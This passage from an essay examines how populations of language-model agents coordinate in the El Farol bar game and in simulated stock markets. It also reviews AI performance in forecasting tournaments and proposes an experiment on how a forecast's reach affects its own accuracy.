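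The title overstates the experiment's result. The level 1 agents made no forecasts. Each tossed a coin that Johnson had weighted to match the capacity, so with one place for seven agents, each tried to use the resource with probability 1/7. Agents tossing such coins overload the resource in about 26 percent of rounds, compared with 91.5 percent for level 5 agents. Agents with a well-chosen coin can therefore do better than agents that learn, but whoever chooses the coin has to know both the capacity and the number of agents. The success of level 5 when places were plentiful is also less impressive than it looks, because typically only three or four agents tried to use the resource even when there was room for more.

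Some agents won often while the system was failing. When the resource had one place, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 percent of the time. But an agent also won by holding back during an overload, so an agent that never tried to use the resource would have won most rounds without forecasting anything.

The levels also differ in variety, learning and grouping, not in model ability. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compared more and less capable commercial models, with four agents and two places. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents choosing by fair coin flips would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson warn that the gap may not be due to model size, because the runs may also have differed in the agents' personalities and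 how they randomised.

Fair coins are also a demanding standard because each agent was instructed to maximise its own score. If the other three agents toss coins, an agent that tries to use the resource wins half the time, while one that holds back wins one time in eight. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each tries about 65 percent of the time, and the system is overloaded in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was therefore close to what selfish, rational players would produce, but the larger models' rate was clearly higher.

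The wording of the instructions mattered more than model size. With three agents and one place, agents whose prompts called them optimistic overloaded the system 89 percent of the time. Cautious agents did so 25 percent of the time, about as often as agents deciding by suitably weighted coin flips would. Communication may help too. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let agents talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance among its 20 agents hovered slightly above the bar's capacity, roughly as in Arthur's simulation.

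### Traders who share information

If everyone expects a bar to be crowded and stays home to avoid the crowd, the bar will be empty and the forecast will be wrong. A shared estimate of what a company is worth instead moves its share price toward that estimate. If all traders think a share is worth $120 and it is trading for less, they buy until the price approaches $120, whether or not they are right.

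In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one share. They set its value at $100, later raised it to $120, and then cut it to $90. At first, all the traders bought and sold at random. The researchers then replaced a growing fraction of them with agents running the same language model. The model was given the current price and a noisy estimate of the share's value.

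The more of these agents there were, the more closely the price followed the value. When they were the only traders, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded the most cautiously. Since the agents received an estimate of the value, the simulation tested whether they would act on good information, not whether they could find it.

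In a second version, every agent also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When the value rises to $120, an agent that accepts the comments values the share at only about $92 to $96, so it sells at $100 when it should buy. With only language-model traders, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction.

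An observer who knew what the agents were reading might have found this market easy to predict, even though its price was a bad guide to the share's value. Shared information can therefore make a population more predictable while making its collective judgement worse. The simulation had no traders who disbelieved the comments. In a real market, such a trader could profit by buying the underpriced share, which would reduce the error.

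Using more models does not necessarily solve the problem. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value did not explain. Let *σ*² be the variance of this part, and *ρ* its average correlation between two models. The average over *N* models then has a variance of

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment *σ*² was 0.021 and *ρσ*² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would leave about half the variance of a single one. More capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference to their correlation.

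The evidence that capability increases the correlation is fairly weak, because the 21 pairs that Ross and colleagues compared came from only seven models. Each of their simulated markets also used a single model, so the simulations do not show that replacing weaker models with stronger ones makes a market riskier.

A market may also be less diverse than a list of its models suggests, because agents using one model can place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Adding an explanation to an announcement of layoffs raised the share of Mistral agents that traded from 14 to 75 percent, and Mistral's share of all orders from 17.5 to 57.4 percent. Across 30 matched markets, adding the explanation changed a surplus of 54 sell orders into a surplus of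 55 buy orders.

When the news was about a company issuing new shares, changing the wording again altered which models traded, but the families' responses offset one another, so the surplus of sell orders hardly changed. In a later test with six new events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This again changed which families traded. When they repeated the test with different texts, however, the same families gained in only three of the six events. A forecaster would therefore need to know how each model responds to the wording of the news. Li and Bandyopadhyay did not measure whether prices became more or less accurate.

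### Why forecasting tournaments are different

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting tournaments. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

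It is disputed whether AI now forecasts as well as the best people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. Dominus (2026) calculates in a forum post that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market prices they were given, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came close. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. These are good reasons to doubt the exact ranking, but not that the systems forecast well.

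Even a clear victory in the Metaculus Cup would be weak evidence about the bar. The contest's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers. A contestant's answer affects neither. If all the contestants give the same accurate forecast, they all score well, but if 100 people all predict that the bar will be quiet, they will all go and all be wrong.

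Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence about populations of forecasters, since contestants predict things like the price of oil, which depends on many traders trying to predict one another. But the contestants forecast the price from outside the market, and they are probably better forecasters than most of the traders.

Betting for money is a closer test, because a bet changes the price. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical, and he was betting while few others had comparable tools. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the company developing the system expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. They would then mostly bet against one another,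 and profits made against weaker opponents are a poor guide to their results in such a market.

An agent that acts on its forecast also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does. It has to know how many people will come if it goes, and how many will come if everyone who reasons as it does goes too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. They have probably improved since, but tournament results do not show by how much.

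### Varying how many agents act on a forecast

A better experiment would control how strongly a forecast affects the outcome. Researchers could have 100 equally capable agents play the El Farol game for several hundred rounds. Before each round, one agent would give a probability for each level of attendance, and the researchers would pass its forecast to 0, 10, 50 or all 99 of the others. The forecaster would know how many agents would receive it.

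Researchers would compare the agent's accuracy with that of a simple forecast based on past attendance, and with that of an outside model that saw the same record but not the agent's forecast. If the agent understands its own influence, it should lose little accuracy when 10 others receive its forecast, and it should do better than the outside model. With 99 recipients, there may be no single number it could correctly announce, so the test would be whether it recognises this and gives a wide range.

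A single evening is weak evidence about a probability, but with AI agents, researchers can rerun the same evening. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with Freeciv, a strategy game in which one can load a saved position and change only one thing. Researchers could likewise restore the agents' memories to their state before a round, then replay the round 100 times with the forecast and 100 times without it. They would then know how much the forecast had changed attendance and could check whether the forecaster had expected that change.

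They should then replace all the agents with more capable ones and, in a separate test, mix different models, keeping the bar the same size in both. They should also record how often the bar is overcrowded, since more capable agents might get better at predicting a crowd without getting better at avoiding one.
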